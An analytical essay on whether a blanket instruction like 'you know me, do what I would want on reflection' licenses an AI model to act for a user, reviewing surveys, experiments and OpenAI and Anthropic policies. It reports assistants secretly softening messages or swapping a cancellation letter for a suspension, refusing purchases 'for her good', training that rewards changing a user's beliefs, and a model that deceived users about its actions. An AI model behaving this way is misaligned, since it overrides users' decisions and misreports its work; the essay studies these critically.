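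A firm could check whether its assistant reads a user's deeper interests by giving it the same decision with and without her history. If careful savers and free spenders both received the same advice that the model gives without a history, the assistant would probably not be reading their deeper interests. Matching advice is sometimes appropriate, because almost everyone is better off not paying a scammer. It is more suspicious when people's values differ, such as on how much of a month's pay a coat is worth.

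### When the assistant shapes what it reads

The assistant can change Ruth's later opinion, which has so far served as the test of whether it was right. In another version of Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice's assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

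They show with a simple model how training can reward this. An assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first time, he rates this at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he rates every later showing at +100. If the assistant adds up his ratings at the time of each showing, its total after *n* showings is:

−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1)

The total is zero after two showings and positive from the third on. An assistant that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does better by changing Bob than by respecting his wishes, even though every rating it collects is sincere.

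An experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* suggests that people may easily accept a decision they didn't make. In an imaginary scenario, 360 participants decided to withdraw their money from a startup and told an assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. They could ask for changes, but 45 of the 60 sent the suspension letter. On average, the 60 didn't think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than participants who received the letter they had asked for did.

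Of the 45 who sent it, 11 still said at the end that they wanted to cancel and 34 said they wanted to suspend. Among participants who received the right letter, 43 percent ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70 percent of those who received the wrong one. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, and the substituted letter seems to have influenced others. A company could present the 34 as satisfied customers whose deeper wishes its assistant had read correctly, but nobody can tell from a participant's final answer which group she belongs to. The assistant's replies were scripted and no real investment was at stake, so the effect may be smaller when people have more to lose.

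Approval in real use is also an unreliable guide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, as well as a weakness of short-term ratings. Either way, an assistant trained on such ratings could treat them as evidence that it had understood its users well.

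The assistant may also have influenced Ruth's original permission, which she gave because she was tired of its questions. An assistant that asks about every brand of rice will probably get more blanket permissions than one that asks only about things that matter, even if neither was designed to obtain them. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) uses the term "autonomy trap" for cases in which giving consent, itself an exercise of autonomy, allows a system to limit the person's autonomy later in ways she couldn't foresee.

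Some influence of this kind is unavoidable. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) argues that people's preferences and interests arise through their relationships and surroundings and are not fixed beforehand. An assistant that answers someone's mail and books her dinners helps create the surroundings in which she forms her habits. After a few years, Ruth may prefer quiet restaurants partly because her assistant kept booking them. Her friends shape her tastes too, and nobody thinks this makes them any less her own. But she can recognize a friend's love of noisy bars as his preference and argue with it, whereas the assistant presents its choices as hers.

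Designers could try to discount the assistant's influence by asking what Ruth would have wanted if she had never used it. Carroll and colleagues consider a version of this and point out that it would discount improvements too, since an assistant might help someone see her own situation better than she would have alone. Nobody can observe what Ruth would have wanted without the assistant, either.

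They also propose a stricter rule, under which the assistant may influence someone only if she would consider the result at least as good as having no assistant, whatever state of mind she was in. The phone plan probably passes, because Ruth wouldn't want to spend an evening comparing tariffs in any state of mind. Softening the message fails, because Ruth, when angry, wanted her own words sent and could have sent them herself. Refusing the coat fails for the same reason if she would otherwise have bought it. But the rule also forbids Walter's assistant to block the gift cards, because Walter, while frightened and on the phone, would rather have no assistant than one that won't let him pay. To allow that block, the rule would need an exception for states of mind that a person has ruled out in advance. Walter ruled his out after losing $2,000 to a scammer, a loss his assistant had no part in.

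## What do people hand over, and do they stand by it later?

Much of the argument about Ruth depends on what someone who types "you know me" probably wants. Surveys, experiments and records of how people use AI agents give some evidence, but most of it concerns delegations much narrower than hers, and hardly any follows people long enough to see whether they stand by what they agreed to.

### Shopping and medical decisions

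Sunstein has surveyed people about what he calls predictive shopping, in which a seller works out what a customer wants and supplies it before she asks. In a national sample of just under 500 people, 41 percent said they would enrol in a programme that bought books for them automatically. Only 29 percent approved of enrolling customers without their consent.

At least 12 percent of the sample must therefore have wanted the programme for themselves while not approving of a seller that enrolled people without asking. The books would be the same either way, so these people seem to have cared about whether the seller asked. This fits the idea that consent makes a difference to gap-filling.

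The survey gives less support to a blanket permission. Most of the sample did not want automatic purchases of even one cheap product, so it would be rash to assume most users would let an assistant decide everything it could. The question was also hypothetical, and Sunstein asked it more than ten years ago, when few people had used anything similar. He also asked about household goods, but the text of his article and its summary of the results give different figures, so they can't show whether people would rather delegate buying soap than buying novels.

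Many patients want a doctor to offer them choices but don't want to make the final decision. Levinson, Kao and colleagues (2005), in *Not All Patients Want to Participate in Decision Making*, analysed a 2002 survey of 2,765 American adults. Of these, 96 percent wanted their doctor to offer them choices and ask their opinion, and 52 percent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, so at least 48 percent wanted both. A doctor who took their willingness to defer as permission to tell them nothing would misunderstand what they want.

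### What people give up to keep control

Some people want to choose for themselves even when a delegate would do better. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, tested this with 50 mostly young people recruited through a London university's website. On each trial, participants chose between two coloured shapes. In one block of trials, the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one earned nothing. In the other, the right shape cost nothing and the wrong one cost £10. Participants first practised alone, looking for rules that made some shapes better than others, but there were none, so everyone was right half the time.

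Participants could then hand each choice to an algorithm after seeing its accuracy and its fee. In the first block, a free algorithm that was right 80 percent of the time would have earned a participant £8 on average, compared with £5 if she chose for herself.

Delegating was the better bet in half of the trials, but participants delegated in only 29 percent, whether they stood to gain or to lose. They chose for themselves almost half the time when delegating was the better bet, and delegated only 5 percent of the time when it was the worse one. Their mistakes cost them about £0.70 per choice on average. Overconfidence does not explain the result, because the researchers accounted for participants' own estimates of their accuracy.

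Participants wrongly kept control far more often than they wrongly gave it up, which supports Sunstein's claim that the choice to delegate isn't especially prone to error. The finding also lets Ruth's defender argue that, because people usually hold on to their choices, someone who hands them over probably means it.

But the experiment left out Ruth's main reason for delegating, which is to save trouble. Picking a shape takes no effort, so an algorithm could only save participants money. Some may also have enjoyed the puzzle, having spent the first part of the study looking for rules. People who are tired of comparing phone plans may be much readier to delegate. Each participant knew what the delegate would decide, how often it was right and what it cost, and gave it one choice at a time. If people are reluctant to delegate even on those terms, we should be slow to read a vague instruction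 as giving up control over everything.

*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) argues that researchers have not reconciled evidence that choice is beneficial with equally good evidence that it can be undesirable. Its main claim, stated in its subtitle, is that ineffective decision-makers give up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security. If something similar happens with AI assistants, the people who grant the widest permissions may be those who trust their own judgment least. They would also find it hardest to object when the assistant is wrong.

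### How much of a task people would give to an AI

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

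| Area | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it | Average, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% | 2.06 |

Most answers fell between the extremes. People wanted a lot of help with travel and much less with emotional support. They were divided on personal finance, with more answers than average at both extremes. An instruction like Ruth's applies equally to a phone plan, a coat and a family quarrel, but most people seem to distinguish between such decisions.

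Communication had the highest share of people who wanted the AI to do everything, at 25.3 percent. The question was about how much of the work the AI should do, so the figure doesn't show that people would accept an assistant softening their messages, as Ruth's did. Someone can want an assistant to draft, address and send all her messages and still expect it to preserve her meaning.

Survey respondents who wanted at least some automation of a task were asked how the AI should do it. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while people stay involved or keep the final say. One respondent wanted an AI to act on its own but get approval for major changes. Another wanted it to find times for an appointment and ask before confirming one.

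The evidence that people want the last word is weaker than those examples suggest. Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, only 8.8 percent explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, approve or overrule. By comparison, 66.2 percent included a request for the AI to help or work alongside the person, and 48 percent included a request for it to carry out the task itself. An answer such as "help me check things and remind me" does not specify who should have the last word.

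People rarely mention what they take for granted. A passenger who tells a taxi driver which way to go doesn't add that he should stop if she asks him to. The survey answers are therefore not evidence of how many people would knowingly give up the final say, though a defender might infer from them that most people don't care about it. The survey also had no question about whether an AI should be able to refuse an order for the user's own good, as Ruth's assistant did with the coat.

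Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust in the AI on a five-point scale went with about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Ruth, who had used her assistant for a year, might therefore delegate a lot. However, we can't tell from the survey whether good experiences lead people to delegate more or whether people who like delegating are quicker to try AI.

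The participants also knew more about AI than most people, and over half used language models at least daily. They judged imaginary tasks in which nothing went wrong. Still, Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 844 work tasks that had a similar result, with workers most often preferring an equal partnership with AI.

### Letting agents act without approval

Programmers who use AI agents decide every day how much to hand over. Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions to find out how much freedom people gave the agent.

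Experienced users gave the agent more autonomy. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while people with 750 or more sessions used it over 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users tended to step in when something seemed unusual.

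Experienced users seem to be shifting from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stopping it when it goes wrong. This is a real standing delegation, and people who turned on automatic approval after hundreds of sessions had a good idea of what they were permitting. But they could suspend the permission at any moment, and a prediction that they would approve on reflection did not entitle the agent to carry on.

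Some of the increase may have causes other than growing trust. Anthropic notes that users may partly be adjusting the settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. People who dislike the tool also stop using it. Suppose 100 people start, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If those 20 stay and half of the others leave, the share using automatic approval rises from 20 to 33 percent without anyone changing their mind.

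Delegating is also unusually safe in programming. Programmers can test the agent's work and usually restore an earlier version if they don't like it. They see results quickly, since a typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki. Ruth could not test her message on her brother first, and weeks later she still didn't know the assistant had changed it.

Asking users to approve every action separately, as critics of blanket consent might prefer, doesn't ensure that their consent is informed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the requests they see, and warns that reviewing them can become a habit. The approval rate can't show how carefully users review the requests, because most are probably for routine commands that careful and careless users alike would approve. But a programmer who clicks "yes" on the sixtieth request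 without reading it has consented to a specific action while knowing very little about it.

Anthropic has since changed the default on several plans to a mode in which Claude works for longer without asking. It says this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though it has a commercial interest in people using its agents more. The new default makes usage records harder to interpret as consent, because people previously had to choose to let the agent act without approval, and now some may never have looked at the setting.

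### Messages people regretted sending

In personal matters, some people regret even what they approved themselves. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions as at least moderate in about 8 percent of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

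In many of the conversations that could distort users' actions, the assistant wrote complete messages for them to send. Sharma and colleagues describe one group of about 50 cases in which users sent such messages to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many said they regretted it immediately, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Across all the conversations, about 18 in every 100,000 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and said so.

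These users had much more control than Ruth. They knew an assistant had written the words, could read them, and pressed "send" themselves. If they could still feel that the message wasn't theirs, asking for approval each time doesn't guarantee that people will stand by what they approve.

People who regret letting an assistant decide for them can still have consented to it, just as a man who regrets a tattoo still agreed to it and can't accuse the tattooist of assault. But their regret is evidence that the assistant didn't serve their deeper interests, and the consent argument also depends on the claim that it did.

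The approval ratings depend heavily on when people give them. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with potential for distortion, but their approval was well below average in conversations where they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Approval was low in the second group partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify those cases. But the difference also makes sense, since someone who approves of a clever message to her ex before sending it doesn't yet know how he will react or how she will feel about it.

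People can also continue to approve of an assistant because they still hold a mistaken belief. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, and most of those who acted on such beliefs continued to hold them. Their approval, like Alice's contentment with the assistant that soothed her worries, does not show that the assistant served them well.

A few users came close to giving Ruth's instruction, telling the assistant that it knew better than they did or asking it to think for them. Sharma and colleagues warn that such deference can be harmful without informed consent or adequate safeguards, though they don't consider it harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to defer to others. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, those in which users treated the assistant as an authority were more likely to show that the user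 had acted against their values or adopted a false belief. The assistant's authority may not have caused this, because people in a crisis may both defer more and make worse decisions. Still, the people who give the broadest permissions may not always be in a good position to give them.

### Changing direction after a commitment

People who change their minds need assistants that will act on the new decision. *When History Overrides Intent* tested this by having six language models spend ten rounds helping a simulated founder think through taking his company public. He then decided to keep it private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of the 90 replies cleanly carried out his decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that only paused or delayed the plan to go public. All 90 runs used the same scenario, so the models may do better in others.

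In the paper's other test, about the executive who had removed Alex, models also made changes that the executive hadn't requested in 71 of the 197 messages they did write. DeepSeek V4-Pro made such changes in 29 of its 44 messages, nearly always by adding an apology, self-blame or other conciliatory language. The changes Ruth's assistant made to her message are therefore realistic, even without a standing delegation.

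The experiment with 360 people who wanted to withdraw from a startup shows how such behaviour affects users. Before changing their minds, the participants had chosen their reasons for investing and worked with the assistant on a letter urging others to join. They then signed a statement explaining why they were pulling out. The assistant responded to their request for a cancellation letter in one of six ways:

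| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Preferred suspension at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88% | 43% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 57% |
| Questioned the decision, citing their own earlier reason | 47% | 65% |
| Questioned the decision without citing their reasons | 55% | 57% |
| Openly opposed the decision | 60% | 60% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 12% | 70% |

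Even politely asking participants whether they wanted the assistant's view first lowered the share who sent the cancellation letter from 88 to 61 percent. The assistant hadn't yet written the letter when it asked, so some may have welcomed the pause and others may have been put off by the extra step. Of the 61 people it asked, 37 chose to hear its view. About two-thirds of them later preferred suspension, compared with 42 percent of those who declined, but people who already had doubts were probably more likely to want to listen. Asking first is still far more respectful than switching the letter, because everyone who sent a letter after being asked sent the one they had requested.

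Many people also changed their minds when the assistant did exactly as they said. Of the 60 people in that group, 53 sent the cancellation letter, but 26 said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment, so at least 19 had sent a letter that no longer matched what they wanted. A defender could argue that if people abandon present instructions within minutes, those instructions deserve less weight than critics give them. But Ruth's general instruction was also a present instruction when she gave it, and nothing about it suggests that it was more stable than her order for the coat.

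More surprisingly, the assistant that switched letters did slightly better than the one that obeyed, if all that matters is whether the letter matched the person's later preference. In the switching group, 11 people sent a suspension letter although they still wanted to cancel, and at most 7 others sent a cancellation letter although they had come to prefer suspension. That makes at most 18 mismatches, compared with at least 19 when the assistant obeyed. Nobody in the switching group had given the assistant permission to switch the letter, which is one more reason not to treat later agreement as a substitute for consent.

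Better evidence of lasting consent would come from people who know what an assistant has done with their permission, can easily end the arrangement, and choose to keep it. The closest evidence comes from people in the British survey on bipolar disorder who supported self-binding after being detained, but they had periods of illness in mind. Wheeler and colleagues call for research that follows users of AI agents over time, through successes and failures. To learn whether Ruth stands by her instruction, researchers would have to show her the two sentences the assistant softened, explain why it refused to buy the coat, and ask whether she wants to continue.

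## Which terms of delegation do today's assistants offer, and which would meet the objection?

The company behind a real assistant would already have decided much of what the single sentence Ruth typed could do, including when the model should ask before acting and which protections a user can turn off. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its decisions in a document called the Model Spec. The version introduced on 29 October 2026 includes examples very close to Ruth's message and her coat, and in both OpenAI tells its models to do something different from what her assistant did.

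### What ChatGPT should do about a likely regret

The French technology site Clubic, in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes two failures that OpenAI wants to avoid. Models that apply instructions word for word go wrong in situations nobody foresaw, and models that secretly decide what a user really wants are paternalistic. If a user writes an angry email that he may regret, for example, ChatGPT should help him think before he sends it, but it must never treat its own prediction as a decision he has made. Ruth's assistant made that mistake when it softened her message.

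OpenAI still lets the model use information about someone to fill gaps in their instructions. In another example, a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. Her pregnancy came up in an earlier conversation, but the message mentions only dietary restrictions. Unlike Ruth, she hadn't dictated the wording, and hardly anyone would want an assistant to announce a pregnancy.

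In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the Substack writer thezvi compares the new version with the old one. Under the spec, the model should check with someone if it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. A prediction about Ruth's deeper interests therefore gives the assistant a reason to ask her a question, but no authority to act against her. If the prediction is wrong, she loses a few seconds instead of a coat. But the assistant would also ask more questions, and she typed her instruction because she was tired of them.

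In the example closest to Ruth's coat, a man has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate cake, it should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask. Ruth never asked anyone to stop her buying clothes, so she has an even stronger claim to have her coat ordered after one question.

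According to thezvi, several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so those examples give little guidance on hard cases. The sweets are a fair example, because little is at stake and one question is often enough to interrupt an impulse. Walter's gift cards are harder. With a scammer on the phone, he would confirm the purchase as often as the assistant asked, and a model that always obeyed after one confirmation would spend his $1,500. Unlike the man with the sweets, Walter predicted that he would insist and told the assistant to refuse anyway. To serve both men, a developer has to let users say how much resistance they want and make the model provide it.

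### Protections a user can and can't turn off

OpenAI ranks its rules by who may change them. Its *Model Release Notes* give the order since September 2025 as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user can override a user-level principle by saying so explicitly, and she can override a guideline just by implying that she wants something else.

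In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to its Model Spec on people's ties to the real world, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Suppose a lonely man understands the risks and asks for a companion that will encourage him to depend on it. Under that rule, ChatGPT should refuse. The rule may well be wise, but OpenAI can't defend it by appealing to consent, because this user doesn't consent to it. OpenAI has to argue either that the paternalism is justified or that a company is responsible for what its product does to people.

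Most ordinary instructions fall outside such rules. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories where it must refuse or answer more safely. An instruction about an expensive coat doesn't obviously fall into any of them.

Since September 2025, OpenAI has instructed its models to minimize irreversible actions, disclose them, and prefer steps the user can undo. The October 2026 version of these instructions made this a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly waive it. Thezvi regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Ruth's sentence would not count as a waiver, since it doesn't mention irreversible actions or disclosure. Her assistant would still have had to tell her about any message she couldn't take back, either before or after sending it.

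OpenAI's rules on honesty also count against unannounced departures. In one example Clubic describes, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed before asking whether the user will pay. Another rule forbids ChatGPT from secretly slanting its answers to fit what it knows about a user. A committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision should get both sides' arguments unless he has explicitly asked for a partisan view. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't quietly leave expensive coats out of Ruth's search results because it thinks she ought to be saving.

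These are instructions to a model, and a model may not follow them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI caught the problem before releasing the model, but a user who relies on her assistant's account of its actions has no protection against such deception. Ruth would do better to rely on records that the assistant doesn't write, such as her sent mail and the shop's receipts.

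Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the contrast has grown. Good character may handle cases that no rule covers, but it is harder for a user to check. Ruth can see whether an assistant stayed under a $40 limit, whereas being told that "it acted as a caring assistant would" leaves her with much the same problem as "it did what you would want on reflection". Users therefore have more need of limits that don't depend on the model's judgment when a developer relies more on that judgment.

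### What a user agrees to when she changes a setting

OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are personal agents that keep working when nobody is talking to them. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* quotes the company's promise of "work done the way you would do it", sometimes before the user thinks to ask. That is close to what Ruth wanted. OpenAI used similar language when it launched its earlier ChatGPT agent. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* criticises an example in which that agent could search a user's calendar and email and help "because it knows you". The campaign group asks which permissions this needs and what other data the agent is processing.

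OpenAI's advice is more cautious than its advertising. On its help page *ChatGPT agent*, it tells users to avoid vague, open-ended prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." Ruth's instruction is vaguer, because it doesn't mention her email.

In OpenAI's examples, the dot mostly prepares an action and leaves the final decision to the user. One dot noticed that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, wrote the invoice, and sent it after getting approval. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement extending the agents to cheaper subscriptions, describes a dot that spots a recently bought television on sale for $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A dot that works this way doesn't need to ask the user what she wants until there is something worth deciding, which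 would have spared Ruth most of the questions she was asked about phone plans.

Users can also give ChatGPT permissions that last. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options for the apps a user connects, such as her email or calendar:

- "Always ask" makes ChatGPT ask before it reads information or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but makes it ask before changes.
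- "Allow low-risk actions" approves minor actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or meet a refusal.
- "Allow all actions" lets it do whatever the app supports without further prompts.

Each of the last three options is a small standing delegation. OpenAI warns that allowing all actions "carries elevated risk" and doesn't offer that option in the standard account-wide setting, though it may be available for a single app. It also says that actions such as sending a message, making a purchase or sharing sensitive information may need extra review, so a user who has allowed only low-risk actions might still see a prompt before the assistant sends a message.

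When ChatGPT asks for approval, it may show a card with the app and the proposed action, and the user can allow the action once or, in some cases, always. She is better informed than Ruth was, because she can see at least one real action. But the card offers her a lasting permission when she wants the prompt to go away. If she presses "Always allow" to send one invitation, she is deciding about future actions while thinking about the invitation. It would be better to offer the permission after she has approved several similar actions, with a list of what it would have covered.

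The four options set when ChatGPT asks, but specify very little about how it judges. They don't specify a purpose or an amount of money, and a user who picks one doesn't learn how the assistant will handle a disagreement with her. Dots add some of what is missing, because they start with built-in rules about when to act alone and users can write custom ones. One limit applies whatever the rules are. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that a dot researching before anyone has made a request can read connected sources and save private notes, but can't use its research tools to send messages, change content in apps or control a browser.

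Withdrawing permission is more complicated than giving it. Changing a setting doesn't disconnect the app, and disconnecting it stops new access but doesn't erase what a dot has already saved. When dots launched, users couldn't view or edit individual memories. They could reset the dot, but that also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks. An assistant that estimates a user's deeper interests uses those memories as evidence. Ruth might want it to forget one bad-tempered remark about her wardrobe without losing a year of useful habits, but she would first need to know that it had kept the remark.

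In a managed workspace, the employer's policy can govern the approval prompts, so employees may never choose the terms of delegation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* says that these agents ask by default before they change anything in an app, but that some apps allow the setting "Never ask". If a manager chooses that setting, the agent's decisions about his colleagues' interests can't be justified by their consent.

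For purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI requires the user's approval each time instead of relying on standing delegation. It announced Wallet in November 2026 in *Mga note ng pag-release*, a Filipino edition of its release notes. Before a dot pays with Wallet, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the payment with her face or fingerprint. Ruth's coat purchase would have gone through as soon as she did this. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, and recommends one rule for every way of paying. It adds that a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits the price but doesn't authorize the dot to buy one.

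OpenAI's Model Spec treats larger tasks more like contracts. Its release notes compare the assistant to a consultant working under a scope of work, who may act only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement about actions, subgoals and costs. In the example Clubic reports, before booking a business trip to London, ChatGPT has to propose precise terms, with a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must never go beyond those terms, even to serve the user's interests. An assistant following that rule can't defend an unauthorized act by showing that the user is better off.

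The London example suggests that implicit agreement covers only the obvious steps of an agreed task, such as comparing flights. A broader reading could weaken the rule, because a company might claim that "you know me" implicitly covers nearly everything. Even explicit permission has limits. An assistant that may pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 without asking should still consider whether the bank details on a bill are a reason to stop.

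### Duties that don't depend on the settings

Ruth can limit what her assistant spends, but she can't easily see who pays its maker. According to Newsroom America, Meta plans to fund its free agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions. That would give Meta a reason to encourage purchases and, if the cut is a percentage, to favor an expensive coat over a cheap one. An assistant funded this way is more likely to neglect Ruth's savings than to protect them too much.

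*Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes a fiduciary duty that is strongest on conflicts of interest. Firms would have to make their assistants disclose such conflicts, remove them, or decline to advise. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised. If a platform had taken money from payday lenders, for example, its assistant would have to tell a user asking about small-business loans, and could do so at the top of its message. Conversational assistants currently have no such duty.

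Its scope is much less definite. The assistant would act in the user's best interests on every subject she raises, and the limits depend on judgments about how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. The proposal favours an assistant that advises and warns over one that acts as a moral authority. For example, someone who asks about gambling might get a helpline number along with the answer. In the coat example, this would support the assistant reminding the user about the flat and then buying the coat.

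The proposal mainly lets users withdraw consent through control over their data, such as disappearing conversations and a right to have information forgotten. It also suggests having the assistant ask about privacy preferences at the start of each conversation, which Ruth would soon find exhausting.

A fiduciary duty applies whether or not the user has thought about it, so it's valuable to people who never open their settings, but it can't replace consent. The duty governs how an assistant uses a permission and doesn't create one, just as a trustee's loyalty wouldn't entitle him to manage a stranger's money. The duty also wouldn't settle what a user may waive. A company could try to obtain consent to self-dealing in its terms of service, so lawmakers would need something like agency law's rule against blanket waivers.

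Personalized privacy assistants have a much narrower job. They learn a person's privacy preferences and make decisions for her, such as how to answer a website's request to track her. In *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025) discussed a hypothetical assistant with a group of experts and with 26 potential users recruited through a Dutch law faculty. Participants generally wanted it to rely mainly on preferences people had set beforehand. They disagreed about whether it should also learn from behaviour, which some thought would itself be intrusive.

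The users wanted immediate updates or regular reports on what the assistant had decided, why, and what followed, including who received which data. They also wanted to review its defaults, overrule its decisions and delete their data quickly with a kill switch. They valued the time such an assistant would save, but also said that it should not make decisions without the user's approval. One way to reconcile these demands is for the user to approve a category of decision, such as refusing all advertising cookies, and let the assistant apply it to each website.

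On conflicts of interest, participants wanted to know who could access their data and discussed whether a public body or a company should run the service. The experts also worried about revocation. One warned that if nearly everyone used these assistants, refusing to delegate might stop being a realistic choice. Ruth could lose that choice too if shops and phone companies came to expect customers to deal with them through agents. The groups were small and nobody had used the product, so the study by Xu and colleagues is better evidence of which terms people think of than of how many people want them.

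In *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, Zeltser advises managers to sort an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and to decide separately how independently the agent may do each. An agent might read mailboxes on its own but need a person's approval to delete a message. It can have more freedom where people can reverse its actions. Each permission has an expiry date, after which the agent must ask again until the person responsible renews it. Repeated reversals can also trigger a review, for example if people undo two of the agent's actions in a quarter. Most of these terms would fit on one screen for a household, without a manager's paperwork.

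### Three permissions for Ruth

Ruth's original sentence was "you know me, do what I would want on reflection". With the same wish to avoid questions, she could have typed this in January:

"Until 30 June, choose my groceries, household goods and phone plan. Spend up to $60 on an order and $40 a month on the phone, and don't sign anything I can't cancel within a month. Tell me every Sunday what you chose, what it cost and how to undo it. Ask me about anything else. Carry out my own orders and messages as I give them, though you may remind me once if you think I've forgotten something."

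If she also worried about buying clothes on a whim, she could have added the overnight hold described earlier, which applies to clothes orders over $200 placed in the evening, even if she insists.

Invented figures can illustrate how much of Ruth's time these permissions take. Suppose that in a year the assistant faces 200 choices within the listed areas and 20 outside them, and that each question takes her a minute. Asking about everything would take 220 minutes. The bounded permission would take 87: 10 to write it, 5 to renew it in July, 52 for a minute's reading every Sunday, and 20 for the remaining questions. The hold would add 7 minutes, 3 to write it and 4 for four held orders.

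| | Original sentence | Bounded permission | Bounded permission with a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a phone plan | Yes, if it is cheap and easy to cancel and the assistant tells her | Yes, up to $40 a month | Yes, up to $40 a month |
| Softening the message without telling her | No | No | No |
| Refusing the coat | No | No, but it may remind her once | Only until noon the next day |
| Ruth's attention in a year | Almost none | 87 minutes | 94 minutes |

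The original sentence takes the least effort, but it permits less than its wording suggests. Its only clear advantage is that it might cover a useful choice Ruth forgot to list. It also leaves someone else to decide what "on reflection" means. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about theories that correct people's preferences for mistakes and missing information. The preferences themselves don't settle what counts as full information, so whoever makes the corrections has to bring in values from outside.

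The bounded permission spares Ruth more than half of the questions, and she knows roughly what she has agreed to. It answers the objection to blanket consent because it gives the assistant so little authority. The assistant fills gaps in areas she has named, at stakes she has set, and has no power to override her. If it picks a poor phone plan, she finds out on Sunday and can cancel.

Ruth's 87 minutes are well spent only if she reads the reports. People who approve request after request often stop looking closely, and she would do the same with a weekly list of forty groceries. The assistant could list the largest and least reversible choices first and minor ones, such as detergent, last. Zeltser tells managers to expect people to trust an AI's proposals too readily, and to have someone recheck a sample. Ruth could do this by checking one choice carefully each month.

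Conflicts of interest remain a weakness. Ruth could add "don't favour companies that pay your maker", but she couldn't tell whether the assistant obeyed. A legal duty to disclose payments would help her most here, because it would put the work on the firm that knows about them.

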